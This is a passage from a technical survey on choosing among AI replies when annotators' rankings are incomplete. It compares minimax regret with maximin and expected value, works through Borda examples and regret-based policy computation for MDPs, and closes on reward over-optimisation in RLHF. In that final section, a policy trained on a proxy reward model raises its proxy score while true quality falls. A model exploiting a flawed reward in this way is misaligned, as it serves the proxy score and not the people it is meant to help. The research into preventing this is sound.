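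Fixing the range of each reward function supplies a common unit, but the scale then depends on which options are available. If the values run from 0 to 1 over the available options, *a* and *b* tie when they are alone, each with a max regret of 1. Adding *c* changes the values of *b* to (0.25, 0.4), and *b* then has the smallest max regret, at 0.75. Because the scale changes, even expected value can violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives. With equal probabilities, *a* and *b* tie at 0.5 when they are alone, but *a* leads *b* by 0.5 to 0.325 once *c* is available. Dividing one value by another, as the distortion criterion does, would remove the unit but require a meaningful zero.

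Medical researchers have a similar problem when patients' outcomes are ordered categories. Zhang, Luo and He (2026) point out in *Orthogonal Policy Learning with Ordinal Outcomes* that a treatment's average effect then depends on the numbers the researcher assigns to the categories.

One reply comes from Manski's general approach, in which society specifies how much each outcome is worth and researchers specify which states of the world are possible. On this view, choosing the units is a value judgement that somebody has to make openly, whichever criterion is used. The reply is fair, but the developer still needs a judgement that annotators' rankings cannot supply.

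### Ignoring how likely each case is

Minimax regret chooses *a* in the original table even if $r_1$ has a probability of only 5%. In that case *a* is worth 0.4 on average and *b* is worth 3.9. Bayesians object that a sensible person would take those probabilities into account. Savage himself gave this view its main theoretical support in 1954, when he proved that anyone whose choices satisfy certain axioms acts as if maximizing expected utility under some prior. Anderson and Zachary infer that any rule without implied probabilities must sometimes violate an axiom that looks reasonable.

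They add that leaving out probabilities still leaves an arbitrary judgement about which scenarios to include. When a decision consists of *n* continuous quantities, at most *n* + 1 scenarios determine the solution. A policy that randomises over four replies has three free probabilities, so at most four reward functions determine it, even if thousands are feasible. A developer who drops one of those four as implausible may get a different policy.

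The usual argument for a worst-case criterion is that a prior over human rewards may have no basis. Hyafil and Boutilier (2004), in *Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty*, describe software that has only a set of feasible utility functions for a user, for example because she has given bounds on some values. They consider minimax regret the most natural criterion when no probabilities are available.

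Equal probabilities are not a neutral substitute, because the resulting averages depend on how the developer lists the possibilities. If she lists $r_2$ twice, the average of *b* rises to 3.33 and that of *a* falls to 2.67, so *b* overtakes *a*, while every worst case stays the same. In the running example, giving equal probability to all 384 combinations of completions gives A and B the same expected Borda score of exactly 5.75, so even a slight suspicion that Annotator 3 prefers A would break the tie.

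Halpern and Leung illustrate this sensitivity with a robot that has dropped a delivery of 1,000 cupcakes and broken either one or ten. The client will accept one broken cupcake but not ten.

| Action | Value if one is broken | Value if ten are broken |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 10,000 | −10,000 |
| Go back | 0 | 0 |
| Open the box and check | 5,001 | −4,999 |

With equal probabilities, checking has the highest expected value. If the probability of one broken cupcake rises to 51%, continuing is best, and if it falls to 49%, going back is best. Minimax regret selects checking because its maximum regret is 4,999, compared with 10,000 for continuing or going back.

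A Bayesian can respond that these reversals matter little. At 51%, continuing beats checking by only 99 units, so a small error in the prior does little harm. Large errors are the greater danger, and their likelihood depends on the data. Lu and Boutilier mention several methods that estimate each option's chance of winning from a known distribution of preferences. A developer with records from thousands of similar annotators can estimate such a distribution, and ignoring it would waste useful information. The prior is much harder to defend for a new population or an unfamiliar kind of prompt.

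Halpern and Leung propose a compromise rule that uses the evidence without requiring a full prior. Each probability distribution in the set is weighted by the probability it gave to the observations, divided by the highest such probability in the set. The rule multiplies each distribution's expected regret by its weight before taking the worst case.

Suppose a passer-by tells the robot that the first 100 cupcakes are intact. This is less likely if ten are broken, so the weight of that hypothesis falls to about 0.39. The weighted max regret of continuing falls from 10,000 to about 3,900, which is below the 4,999 for checking, so the robot should continue. Without weights, both hypotheses would count fully and the robot should still check. As observations from a stable source accumulate, the weighted rule approaches expected value. Weighting would suit Bradley–Terry data well, since each answer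 makes some reward functions less likely without ruling them out.

### Axioms that separate the criteria

Maximin and minimax regret share several axioms. *Maximin Safety* (2015) names two: symmetry, which treats no state as more likely than another, and ambiguity aversion, which ranks a random mixture of two equally good acts at least as high as either act. The criteria differ on whether a choice between two acts may depend on which other acts are available, and on whether it may depend on the zero point of each reward function.

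| Criterion | Can an unchosen new option change the choice? | Can adding a constant to one reward function change the choice? | Probabilities required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | No | No | One prior |
| Maximin | No | Yes | None |
| Minimax regret | Only if it is strictly best somewhere | No | None |
| Maxmin expected utility | No | Yes, unless the set has one prior | A set of priors |
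| Minimax expected regret | Only if it is strictly best somewhere | No | A set of priors |

Anderson and Zachary report that Stoye found eight axioms that together imply minimax regret. *Maximin Safety* derives a different rule by replacing the axiom about options that are never best with a counterpart about options that are never worst. This rule measures how far each option stays above the worst one available and picks the option whose smallest margin is largest. The paper argues that this is about as reasonable as minimax regret, which suggests that the axioms alone will not decide between the two rules.

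Manski thinks the axiomatic theorems help to interpret a pattern of choices but don't prescribe what anyone should choose. He starts from what the decision maker wants to achieve and what she knows, and he accepts that a choice under this kind of uncertainty can be reasonable without being provably optimal. For fitted rewards, the arbitrary zero point is a strong practical argument for regret over maximin. But if outsiders can add options, the objection that regret depends on irrelevant alternatives becomes more serious.

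### When minimax regret becomes a threshold

With only two options, minimax regret reduces to a simple test. Economists study such choices under the heading of partial identification, which covers problems where even unlimited data would only narrow a quantity to a range. Suppose the value of *a* minus the value of *b* lies between *L*, which is negative, and *U*, which is positive. Choosing *a* risks a regret of −*L*, and choosing *b* risks *U*. Minimax regret therefore selects *a* if

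$$\frac{L+U}{2}>0,$$

that is, if the midpoint of the range is above zero. In the original table the difference is 6 or −4, so the midpoint is 1 and the rule selects *a*. Halving $r_1$ turns the 6 into 3 and moves the midpoint to −0.5. For Annotator 1, whose feasible weights put the reward of B minus that of A between −1/3 and 4/3, the rule selects B.

Manski shows that a decision maker who uses minimax regret and can divide a population between two treatments will do so. The share that receives *b* is −*L*/(*U* − *L*), which is 40% in the original table. Dividing the population lowers the maximum regret from 4 to 2.4, because neither possible mistake affects everyone.

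Zhang, Luo and He derive a threshold for choices in which some people benefit and others do not. Let η be the share of people who would benefit from a new treatment. If each of them gains *g* and everyone else loses *l*, the treatment is worthwhile when η exceeds *l*/(*g* + *l*). The data provide only bounds on η, so the minimax-regret rule is to treat when the midpoint of those bounds exceeds the threshold. Suppose η lies between 50% and 80%, so the midpoint is 65%. If gains and losses are equal, the threshold is 50% and the rule is to treat. If the loss is three times the gain, the threshold rises to 75% and the rule is not to treat.

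These tests assume the bounds are known, but in practice they come from noisy samples. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) describes a result by Yata for possibilities that lie on a line between one state and its mirror image. If the data are informative about the position on that line, the minimax decision depends on whether a weighted sum of the data is at least zero; otherwise, it is made by a fair coin toss.

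Wide bounds can leave more than one optimal decision rule. Suppose an experiment estimates an effect with standard error σ, and the effect in the population of interest may differ from the experimental one by up to *k*. *Epsilon-Minimax Solutions of Statistical Decision Problems* (2025) reports that once *k* reaches about 1.25σ, infinitely many decision rules achieve the same minimax regret. *Statistical Decisions and Partial Identification* (2026) likewise finds that the optimal rule is not unique in a case where the estimated bounds leave the sign of the effect open. A decision maker then needs another reason to choose among these rules, such as the simplicity of a threshold rule.

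The midpoint test does not extend to three or more options, because each option's max regret then depends on its strongest rival. That rival can differ between options, as it does for *a* and *b* once *c* is available.

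## Constructing the least favourable completion of a partial ranking

With four replies and three annotators, a developer could find each reply's max regret by checking all 384 combinations of completions. With ten replies and only one compared pair from each of the three annotators, there would be about 6 × 10¹⁸ combinations. Lu and Boutilier avoid this search by building the worst combination directly, for one choice and one rival at a time.

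### Splitting the problem by rival and by annotator

Call the choice *a* and the rival *w*. The pairwise max regret of *a* against *w* is the largest amount by which *w* can outscore *a* over the feasible set:

$$\mathrm{PMR}(a,w)=\max_{v\in C}\;\big[s(w,v)-s(a,v)\big].$$

*C* is the set of all combinations of completions, and *s*(*x*, *v*) is the score of option *x* under combination *v*. The max regret of option *a* is its largest pairwise max regret against any rival, and the rival that attains it is the witness. Computing max regret requires finding the worst combination and the best option under it. Both steps are maximizations, so a program can do them in either order, which allows it to fix the rival first.

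An option's Borda score is a sum over annotators, so the lead of *w* over *a* is also a sum, with one term per annotator. One annotator's completion doesn't restrict another's, so the largest total lead is the sum of the largest individual leads. This gives a short procedure:

1. Fix a choice *a* and a rival *w*.
2. Complete each annotator's ranking so that *w* leads *a* by as much as her answers allow.
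3. Add the leads.
4. Repeat for every other rival and keep the largest total, which is the max regret of *a*.

After doing this for every option, the developer chooses the one with the smallest maximum regret. Lu and Boutilier describe the procedure as a game in which the developer picks an option and an adversary then fills in the missing answers to maximise that option's regret.

### Placing the other options

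Step 2 needs no search either. Let *m* be the number of options, and let an annotator's answers stand for her whole partial ranking. The largest lead of *w* over *a* in her ranking is

$$\text{lead}=\begin{cases}-(b+1) & \text{if her answers place } a \text{ above } w,\\[2pt] (m-1)-u-l & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where *b* is the number of options that her answers place between *a* and *w*, *u* is the number they place above *w*, and *l* is the number they place below *a*.

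Suppose her answers place *a* above *w*. The lead is then negative, and the worst completion puts the two as close together as possible. If an option must be below *a* but has no fixed order relative to *w*, the program puts it below *w*. If it must be above *w* but has no fixed order relative to *a*, the program puts it above *a*. Options with no fixed order relative to either can all go above *a* or all go below *w*. Only the *b* options that must lie between *a* and *w* remain there, so *w* is *b* + 1 places below *a*.

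If her answers place *w* above *a*, or leave their order open, the worst completion puts *w* as high and *a* as low as her answers allow. Only the *u* options that must be above *w* go above it, and only the *l* options that must be below *a* go below *a*. No option is in both groups, because an option that must be below *a* and above *w* would force *a* above *w*. The remaining *m* − 2 − *u* − *l* options go between *w* and *a*, so *w* is *m* − 1 − *u* − *l* places higher than *a*.

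Annotator 2, who ranks B above A above C and has said nothing about D, illustrates both formulas. If the choice is A and the rival is B, nothing has to be above B and only C has to be below A, so the lead is 3 − 0 − 1 = 2. The completion B, D, A, C attains this lead by placing D between B and A. If the choice is B and the rival is A, the lead is −1, and D can go first or last without changing it. If the choice is B and the rival is C, the lead is −2, because A must lie between them.

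### The regret of each reply

The table applies the formula to every choice and rival in the running example.

| Choice | Rival | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Annotator 3 | Pairwise max regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| A | C | −1 | −1 | 3 | 1 |
| A | D | −1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| B | A | 3 | −1 | 3 | 5 |
| B | C | 2 | −2 | 3 | 3 |
| B | D | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| C | A | 3 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
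| C | B | 3 | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| C | D | 2 | 3 | −1 | 4 |
| D | A | 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| D | B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| D | C | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 |

The max regrets are 6 for A, 5 for B, 8 for C and 9 for D, so minimax regret selects B. B is the witness against A, C and D, and the witnesses against B are A and D.

Against A, the least favourable rankings are B, A, C, D for Annotator 1; B, D, A, C for Annotator 2; and B, C, D, A for Annotator 3. B then scores 9, the highest possible score, and A scores 3. Against B, one set of least favourable rankings is A, C, D, B for Annotators 1 and 3 and B, A, C, D for Annotator 2. A then scores 8 and B scores 3.

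D, the other witness against B, has lost both of its recorded comparisons, but it scores 7 to B's 2 if the three rankings are A > D > C > B, D > B > A > C, and C > D > A > B. The program must therefore check every rival, because checking only the apparent favourites would miss this case.

### Why maximin selects a different reply

The same stored answers give each reply's guaranteed Borda score, which is the number of replies that must rank below it, summed over annotators. A is guaranteed 3 points: 2 from Annotator 1, who prefers it to C and D, and 1 from Annotator 2, who prefers it to C. B is guaranteed 2 points, both from Annotator 2, while C is guaranteed 1 and D none. Maximin therefore picks A.

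The two criteria disagree because of one answer, Annotator 2's preference for B over A. Without it, both criteria would select A, because B would have a guaranteed score of 0 and a max regret of 9, while A would still have 3 and 6. The answer raises B's guaranteed score to 2, which is still less than A's 3. But it also changes Annotator 2's largest lead for A over B from 3 to −1, which lowers B's max regret from 9 to 5. A's max regret stays at 6 because Annotator 2 already ranked B first in A's worst case.

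Maximin counts the points B gains from this answer, but not the limit that the answer puts on A. B may have 9 when A has its lowest score of 3, whereas no rival can have more than 7 when B has its lowest score of 2.

Fitted rewards have an arbitrary zero point, which was a practical reason to prefer regret to maximin. Borda scores don't have this problem because last place is always worth 0 points. The choice between A and B therefore depends on what the developer wants to guard against. A guarantees one more point, while B limits how much better the best available reply could have been.

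### An option that cannot win but has the smallest regret

The placement rules need a small change for nonlinear scoring rules, where an option can lose more points by dropping one place at some positions in a ranking than at others. Under 2-approval, an option gets one point from each annotator who ranks it in their top two. Suppose an annotator's answers place *a* above *w* and leave the other two options free. If both free options are at the bottom, *a* and *w* each get a point. If both are at the top, neither gets one. If one is at the top and the other at the bottom, *a* is second and *w* third, so *a* leads by a point. The program therefore tries every way to split the free options between the top and the bottom and keeps the one that is worst for *a*.

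The earlier example in which the safest choice, Y, was not a possible winner also uses 2-approval. Lu and Boutilier build such examples for any number *k*, using 4*k* + 1 annotators and five options, here called X, Y, Z, P and Q.

- *k* annotators have X and Y as their top two.
- *k* annotators have Y and Z as their top two.
- The other 2*k* + 1 annotators rank X above P above Y, and Z above Q above Y, but have not compared X or P with Z or Q.

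Each annotator in the largest group must rank Y last, so Y scores 2*k* in every completion. These annotators must rank X or Z first, because every other option has X or Z above it. X and Z therefore score at least 4*k* + 1 between them, so in every completion at least one of them beats Y, as in the earlier version with *k* = 1. The next table gives the results for *k* = 10, with 41 annotators.

| Option | Lowest score | Highest score | Max regret |
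|---|---|---|---|
| X or Z | 10 | 31 | 21 |
| Y | 20 | 20 | 11 |
| P or Q | 0 | 21 | 31 |

The least favourable completion for X puts Z and Q at the top of the largest group's rankings, which leaves X with 10 points and gives Z 31. Y can fall at most 11 points short of the winner. As *k* grows, Y's maximum regret approaches half that of X or Z.

*Comparing Election Methods Where Each Voter Ranks Only Few Candidates* (Bentert and Skowron, 2019) gives an even smaller case. Four voters rank five candidates. First place is worth 3 points, second, third and fourth are worth 1 each, and last is worth 0. Each voter names a different first choice, and all four name the same candidate second. That candidate always scores 4 and cannot win, because at least two of the others score 5 or more in every completion. But its max regret is only 2, since no rival can score more than 6. Each of the others has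 a max regret of 3, because it could score as little as 3 while a rival scores 6.

A developer may be uncomfortable choosing an option that is certainly not the best. Lu and Boutilier suggest that anyone who insists on a possible winner should at least select the one with the smallest max regret. In the 41-annotator example, this means X or Z, and choosing either nearly doubles the worst-case loss.

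### Scores that are not sums

Adding up separate leads works because a Borda score is a sum. Under voting rules that combine annotators' rankings differently, the worst completion of one ranking can depend on how the program completes the others.

Maximin voting, which is different from the maximin criterion, is one such rule. An option's score is found by counting the annotators who prefer it to each rival and taking the smallest count. Suppose two annotators rank *a* above *w* and have not placed *x* or *y*. If one puts only *x* above *a* and the other puts only *y* above *a*, then *a* has one supporter against each and scores 1. If both put *x* above *a*, then *a* has no supporters against *x* and scores 0. The worst case therefore requires both annotators to place the same option above *a*.

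Lu and Boutilier coordinate the completions by fixing a third option, the one against which *a* will do worst. For an annotator who must rank *a* above *w*, the program puts this option above *a* if her answers allow it. *a* then loses one supporter and the score of *w* falls by at most one, so the lead of *w* cannot shrink. The program puts any other option that her answers don't order relative to *a* or *w* below *w*. It then repeats the calculation for every third option and keeps the largest lead.

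Under Bucklin voting, an option's score is the smallest number *k* for which more than half of the annotators rank it in their top *k*, and the option with the lowest score wins. To find the worst case, the program checks whether the rankings can be completed so that *w* is in the top *k*′ for a majority of annotators while *a* is outside the top *k* for enough of them to prevent a majority. If an annotator must rank *a* above *w*, their completed ranking may help with one of these aims but not both, because placing free options above *a* pushes both *a* and *w* down, while placing them below *w* lets both rise.

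The program therefore counts annotators and assigns the flexible ones where they are needed. With five annotators, each aim requires three. If all five can help with either aim but not both, the worst case is impossible, because meeting both aims would take six annotators. If one annotator can help with both, each aim needs two more, and the other four are enough. The worst completion of an annotator's ranking here depends on how many others are helping with each aim.

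Egalitarian voting avoids this difficulty even though its score is not a sum. It scores an option by the lowest place any annotator gives it. Lu and Boutilier show that, for an annotator who must rank *a* above *w*, the program can always put the free options below *w*. This placement could fail to give the worst case only if *w* cannot outscore *a*, and such a rival never determines the max regret.

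### How long the calculation takes

For *n* annotators and *m* options, the Borda calculation classifies the *m* options in each of the *n* rankings, once for every pair of a choice and a rival. There are about *m*² such pairs, so the total work grows as *nm*³.

| Voting rule | How the program completes the rankings | Growth in running time |
|---|---|---|
| Borda and other positional rules | One annotator at a time | *nm*³ |
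| Egalitarian | One annotator at a time | *nm*³ |
| Maximin voting | One annotator at a time, for each third option | *nm*⁴ |
| Bucklin | Jointly, by counting flexible annotators | *nm*⁵ |
| Copeland, ranked pairs | No efficient general method known | co-NP-hard |

With 1,000 annotators and 50 options, *nm*³ is 125 million, which is easy for a computer. For Bucklin voting the figure is about 300 billion. In all these cases the computation grows only in proportion to the number of annotators, so adding annotators increases it much less than adding options does.

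Copeland's rule gives an option one point for each rival it beats by majority and half a point for each tie. Ranked pairs accepts majority victories from largest to smallest, skipping any that would create a cycle. Computing minimax regret is co-NP-hard for both rules, so most computer scientists expect that no fast general method exists.

Minimax regret is zero exactly when there is a necessary winner, counting ties as wins. A fast method for computing it would therefore also quickly determine whether a necessary winner exists, a problem Xia and Conitzer had already proved co-NP-hard for both rules. The same argument covers plurality with a runoff. However, a fast test for a necessary winner need not lead to a fast method for computing regret.

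A developer can usually choose the scoring rule, and these results are a reason to prefer Borda. But they concern only speed, not how well Borda's equal steps between ranks describe what annotators value.

### Is the worst case too far-fetched?

The least favourable completion can assign the annotators an unusual set of rankings. In the worst case for A, all three annotators put B first, although only one of them has compared B with any other option. Only 2 of the 384 combinations give A its maximum regret of 6, and only 7 give B its maximum regret of 5. The adversary also chooses a different completion for each option, so the two maximum regrets cannot both occur.

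The method reaches such extremes because it treats annotators as unrelated, when in practice people often agree. If all three annotators shared one ranking, their five answers would determine that it is B, A, C, D, and B would win with zero regret. Real groups fall between complete agreement and complete independence, and a developer who knows roughly how much the annotators agree could work with a much smaller feasible set.

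One way to use this knowledge is imputation, which predicts each missing answer. Lu and Boutilier describe work by Doucette and colleagues, who trained classifiers to predict the missing parts of ballots and then ran ordinary voting rules on the completed ballots. Doucette and colleagues tested this on several datasets but offered no theoretical guarantee.

In the running example, predicting each missing answer from the other annotators' answers gives everyone the ranking B, A, C, D, so B scores 9 and A scores 6. The order of A and B depends on a single answer from Annotator 2, which the imputation copied to the other two annotators. A more neutral imputation gives each option half a point for every unanswered pair, and then A and B tie at 5.5.

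Probabilistic completion, which estimates each option's chance of winning, keeps the uncertainty that imputation discards. Lu and Boutilier cite methods of this kind by Hazon and colleagues and by Bachrach and colleagues. Hazon and colleagues' method requires each annotator's ranking to be drawn independently from the distribution. Bachrach and colleagues show that counting completions exactly is intractable in general but that randomised estimates are fast. B outscores A in 166 of the 384 combinations, A outscores B in 162, and they tie in 56, so if all combinations are equally likely, the two replies are almost equally likely to outscore each other.

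Bentert and Skowron's simulations suggest that the choice of method may matter little for some kinds of data. They generated elections with 50 candidates and up to 1,000 voters, each ranking only their top two, five or eight candidates. They compared a rule that maximizes the worst-case ratio of the chosen candidate's score to the best score, one that maximizes the guaranteed score, and one that gives every unranked candidate the average score of the unranked places. The three performed almost identically on Borda scores, with averaging slightly ahead.

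The ballot format probably explains much of this. If each voter ranks her top two of 50 candidates, the guaranteed score gives a candidate 49 or 48 points for each appearance. Averaging also gives 23.5 points to every candidate a voter omits, so an appearance is worth 25.5 or 24.5 points more than an omission. Both rules therefore come close to counting how often a candidate appears. Scattered comparisons are less regular, and in the running example the guaranteed score picks A, half-points leave a tie, and minimax regret picks B. The simulations are good evidence that pessimism does little harm with top-ranked lists, but much weaker evidence about isolated pairs.

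### When answers are not missing at random

Imputation and averaging work best when the reason an answer is missing has nothing to do with the answer. Bentert and Skowron show that these methods can work well if the developer controls which pairs annotators see. If each voter compares two candidates chosen at random, a candidate's share of wins is, on average, proportional to its true Borda score.

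Which answers are missing often depends on the ranking. People may volunteer opinions only about things they love or hate, or report only a favourite. Migali, Genalti and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Rank from Incomplete Rankings*, model this as positional censoring: each person has a full ranking, and a separate mechanism determines which positions in it the observer sees compared. A related version of their work, *Robust Learning to Rank from Incomplete Rankings under Positional Censoring*, lists reward modelling among its applications.

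They tested three established methods. The first ranks items by their share of wins. The second, Rank Centrality, follows wins from item to item in a random walk. The third fits a Plackett–Luce model, the extension of Bradley–Terry to full rankings, to the pairs. All three recovered the order of ten items well when the observed pairs were random. In another simulation, with 15 items, the observer saw only the order within each person's top three and within her bottom three. None of the methods recovered the true ranking, even with millions of observations.

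In a simplified version of one of their examples, replies E and F are excellent, G is poor and H is terrible. Half of the annotators rank them E, F, G, H and the other half F, E, G, H. The observer sees only how each annotator compares her top two replies and how she compares her bottom two. E and F each win half of their comparisons and G wins all of its comparisons, so ranking by share of wins puts the poor reply first.

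Minimax regret makes the same mistake and selects G, because for each pair of annotators, one from each half, G has a max regret of 3 while E and F each have 5. But its estimate of the possible loss is exactly right. The least favourable completion against G, with E as the rival, is E, F, G, H for one annotator and F, E, G, H for the other. These are the annotators' real rankings, in which E scores 5 and G scores 2. A developer who had dismissed this completion as far-fetched would have underestimated the loss.

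The feasible set makes no assumption about why an answer is missing, so the true loss cannot exceed the max regret as long as the recorded answers are correct and each annotator's preferences are transitive. Imputation does not guarantee this. However, the bound can be loose, and it doesn't show which of the possible worlds is real.

Migali and colleagues show that one can sometimes answer that question with more data. Their algorithm, PIRATE, orders each pair of items using only the comparisons between those two. Once one item's lead is too large to be chance, PIRATE ranks that item higher, then infers the order of other pairs by transitivity. If annotators occasionally rank G above one of the excellent replies, F and G will sometimes both be in the top two or the bottom two. F should win most of those rare comparisons, even though G has the better overall record. PIRATE was the only method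 in the 15-item simulation to recover the true order.

Rare comparisons increase the amount of data required. That amount depends on how often a pair appears multiplied by the square of the difference between the two items' shares of wins. If the hardest pair appears in 2% of rankings and one item wins 60% of the time, this product is 0.02 × 0.2² = 0.0008. For four items and 95% confidence, the proven upper bound on the average number of rankings needed is then about 2.6 million. The lower bound for problems this hard is only about 130, so the real requirement could be far smaller.

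PIRATE also assumes that the population has one underlying order, that every ranking has some chance of occurring, and that swapping two correctly ordered items in a ranking makes that ranking less likely. The simplified example breaks the second assumption because nobody ever ranks G above E or F. The observer would see the same answers if every annotator ranked G and H above both E and F, and so could not learn which pair is better from any amount of this kind of data.

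## Computing robust policies from uncertain rewards

Comparing every option with every rival is practical for fifty replies, but there are too many policies to compare this way. A system that chooses among 5 actions in each of 10 situations has nearly ten million deterministic policies. A language model that writes 128 tokens (word fragments) from a vocabulary of 50,000 can produce about 10⁶⁰¹ different replies. An algorithm therefore has to find the worst case without listing every choice.

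### A game between a policy and an adversary

A Markov decision process (MDP) describes a task in which each action affects the situations that follow. It consists of states, actions, the probability of each next state, and a reward *r*(*s*, *a*) for taking action *a* in state *s*. A discount factor γ below 1 makes later rewards count less. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012; first presented in 2009) studies the case where the developer knows the transition probabilities but not the rewards. She knows only that the reward function lies in a feasible set *R* defined by linear inequalities, such as the half-space constraints that come from comparisons.

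A policy can be described by its visitation frequencies, where *f*(*s*, *a*) is the expected number of times it takes action *a* in state *s*, with later visits discounted. If the discount factor γ is 0.95, a policy that repeats one action in one state forever has a frequency of 1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + …, or 20. The policy's value is the sum of each frequency times its reward, written *r*·*f*, so an error of 0.1 in the reward for that state and action would change the value by 2.

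Minimax regret then takes the form

$$\min_f\;\max_{r\in R}\;\max_g\;\big[r\cdot g-r\cdot f\big].$$

The developer chooses the policy *f*. The adversary chooses a reward function *r* and the policy *g* that is best under *r*. This *g* is the witness against *f*.

Planners often solve MDPs by dynamic programming, working backwards one step at a time. Regan and Boutilier doubted that this would work for regret, because the adversary could choose rewards separately at each step, using one reward function early in the task and a contradictory one later. In *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020) partly address this problem by writing the regret from a state as the loss from the current action, assuming optimal behaviour afterwards, plus the expected regret from the next state. Dynamic programming on this equation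 is exact when the uncertainties are independent. Rewards learned from comparisons usually are not independent, because the same feature weights determine the reward in every state. For such cases their method trades some solution quality for speed.

### Adding one constraint at a time

For a fixed policy, the largest regret always occurs at a corner of the feasible set. If the developer knows each of 50 rewards only to within an interval, the set has 2⁵⁰ corners, or about 10¹⁵. Regan and Boutilier avoid listing them by constraint generation, which builds up a short list of the adversary's best moves:

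1. Start with any list of pairs (*r*, *g*), possibly an empty one.
2. Find the policy *f* whose largest regret against the listed pairs is smallest. This is the master problem, and its solution gives a regret of *z*.
3. Find the pair that gives *f* the largest regret over the whole feasible set. This is the subproblem.
4. If that regret equals *z*, stop. Otherwise add the pair to the list and return to step 2.

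The true minimax regret lies between the master problem's *z* and the subproblem's regret. It can't be below *z*, because the master problem limits the adversary to the listed moves, and it can't be above the subproblem's regret, because the developer can achieve that regret by using the current *f*. She can therefore stop early and still know the most she could be from the optimum.

Annotator 1's case has a single state. Her two answers, together with the constraint that the weights sum to 1, restrict the feasible weights to a line segment. The four replies have the following values at the segment's ends.

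| Reply | Length weight 1/3, source weight 2/3 | Length weight 2/3, source weight 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 7/3 | 8/3 |
| B | 11/3 | 7/3 |
| C | 7/3 | 5/3 |
| D | 4/3 | 8/3 |

Suppose the program starts with an empty list and a policy that always gives A. The subproblem finds a regret of 4/3 at the left end, where B is best. With that pair on the list, the master problem switches to B and reports *z* = 0. The subproblem then finds a regret of 1/3 at the right end, where A is better than B. With both pairs on the list, the best policy gives A with probability 0.2 and B with probability 0.8, for a regret of 4/15 at either end. The subproblem finds no larger regret, so the program stops.

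Manski's formula for two treatments gives the same split. Always giving B has a maximum regret of 1/3. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026) considers only policies that choose one fixed action in each state, and in this example that restriction would raise the minimax regret by a quarter.

### How large a problem the method can solve

The master problem is a linear program, which computers solve quickly. The subproblem is much harder because it multiplies two unknowns, the reward function and the adversary's policy. Regan and Boutilier turn it into a mixed-integer program, with a yes-or-no variable for each state-action pair.

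They tested the method on 20 random MDPs with ten states and five actions. The method needed few constraints, and the gap between the two bounds shrank quickly in the early rounds. But the time needed to find an exact solution grew faster than the number of states, and they concluded that exact computation was feasible only for small MDPs.

The approximation lets the yes-or-no variables take fractional values. It then takes the reward function from the solution to this easier problem and computes the best policy for it. That reward function is feasible, so the resulting regret could occur, but it may not be the maximum. The average error in minimax regret was well under 10%. With this approximation, each computation took less than three seconds on a problem with 90 states and 10 actions, in which a program divides computing resources between two servers.

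The minimax-regret policies also came much closer to the best policy under the true rewards than maximin policies did. However, the rewards were drawn at random within known intervals and a simulated user answered every question correctly, so the tests provide little evidence about noisy human comparisons. Maximin also took less computation because it requires solving only two linear programs.

Later work tried to make the subproblem easier. The adversary only needs policies that are optimal for some feasible reward function, which Regan and Boutilier (2010) call nondominated in *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies*. Given a list of these policies, the algorithm can solve one small linear program for each and keep the worst result. On MDPs with three to seven states, this took roughly a tenth as long as the mixed-integer method.

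The number of nondominated policies depends mainly on how many reward parameters are unknown. When the reward depended on two attributes of the state, going from 4 to 64 states raised the average number only from 3.5 to 11.3. With 64 states and more unknown parameters, the number grew much faster.

| Unknown reward parameters | Average number of nondominated policies | Average time to find them |
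|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 second |
| 4 | 10 | 5 seconds |
| 6 | 760 | 20 minutes |
| 8 | 6,116 | 22 hours |

This is another reason to describe rewards with a few shared features. The problem remains hard, because Xu and Mannor proved in 2009 that computing a minimax-regret policy for uncertain rewards is NP-hard. *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (2012) still describes listing the nondominated policies as a challenge.

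An incomplete list of policies can be good enough. Let ε be the most that the best listed policy can fall short of the best policy overall, under any feasible reward function. Regan and Boutilier, in *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, show that using the incomplete list understates minimax regret by at most ε, and that the chosen policy's max regret is within 2ε of the minimum. Their algorithm repeatedly finds the reward function with the largest shortfall and adds the best policy for it. In their tests, 500 policies reduced the error to less than 1% of its starting value. New answers also shrink the feasible set, so the program can replace policies that are no longer optimal for any reward function in it.

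### Reward over-optimisation

None of these methods could handle a neural reward model with millions of parameters. RLHF systems usually train the policy on a single fitted reward model. If training continues long enough, the reward model's scores often keep rising after the replies have started to get worse, a problem called reward over-optimisation.

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) describes a controlled study by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, who trained a policy on a proxy reward model and used a stronger "gold" reward model to stand in for true quality. As the policy moved away from the initial model, the proxy score kept increasing, while the gold score rose and then fell.

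One cause is that choosing the reply with the highest score favours replies whose scores are too high. If a thousand replies are equally good and the reward model's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5, the top-scoring reply will be overrated by about 1.6 on average. Training makes this worse by steering the policy towards unusual replies, about which the annotators' comparisons provide little information.

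The usual safeguard is a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. Wang and colleagues object that this penalty limits how far the policy can follow a faulty objective but does not correct it, and that it may exclude good policies far from the reference policy. They propose changing the reward itself by minimizing worst-case regret over a set of plausible reward functions.

### An error budget for each prompt

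The method treats a complete reply as a single action, so each prompt is a choice among a very large number of possible replies. For one prompt, let $\hat r_i$ be the fitted reward of reply *i* and $\pi_i$ the probability that the policy produces it. Because people differ in what they value, the uncertainty is about a distribution of reward functions. The feasible set contains every distribution within a Wasserstein distance δ of the fitted reward model.

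This set reduces to something much simpler. A policy's average value depends only on the average reward of each reply, so two distributions with the same averages are interchangeable. Wang and colleagues measure the distance between two reward functions by adding up the absolute differences over all replies, which mathematicians call the ℓ1 norm. The feasible average rewards $s_i$ are then exactly those that satisfy

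$$\sum_i |s_i-\hat r_i|\le\delta.$$

The adversary thus has a total budget of δ for changing the rewards on each prompt. Under this budget, the policy's max regret is

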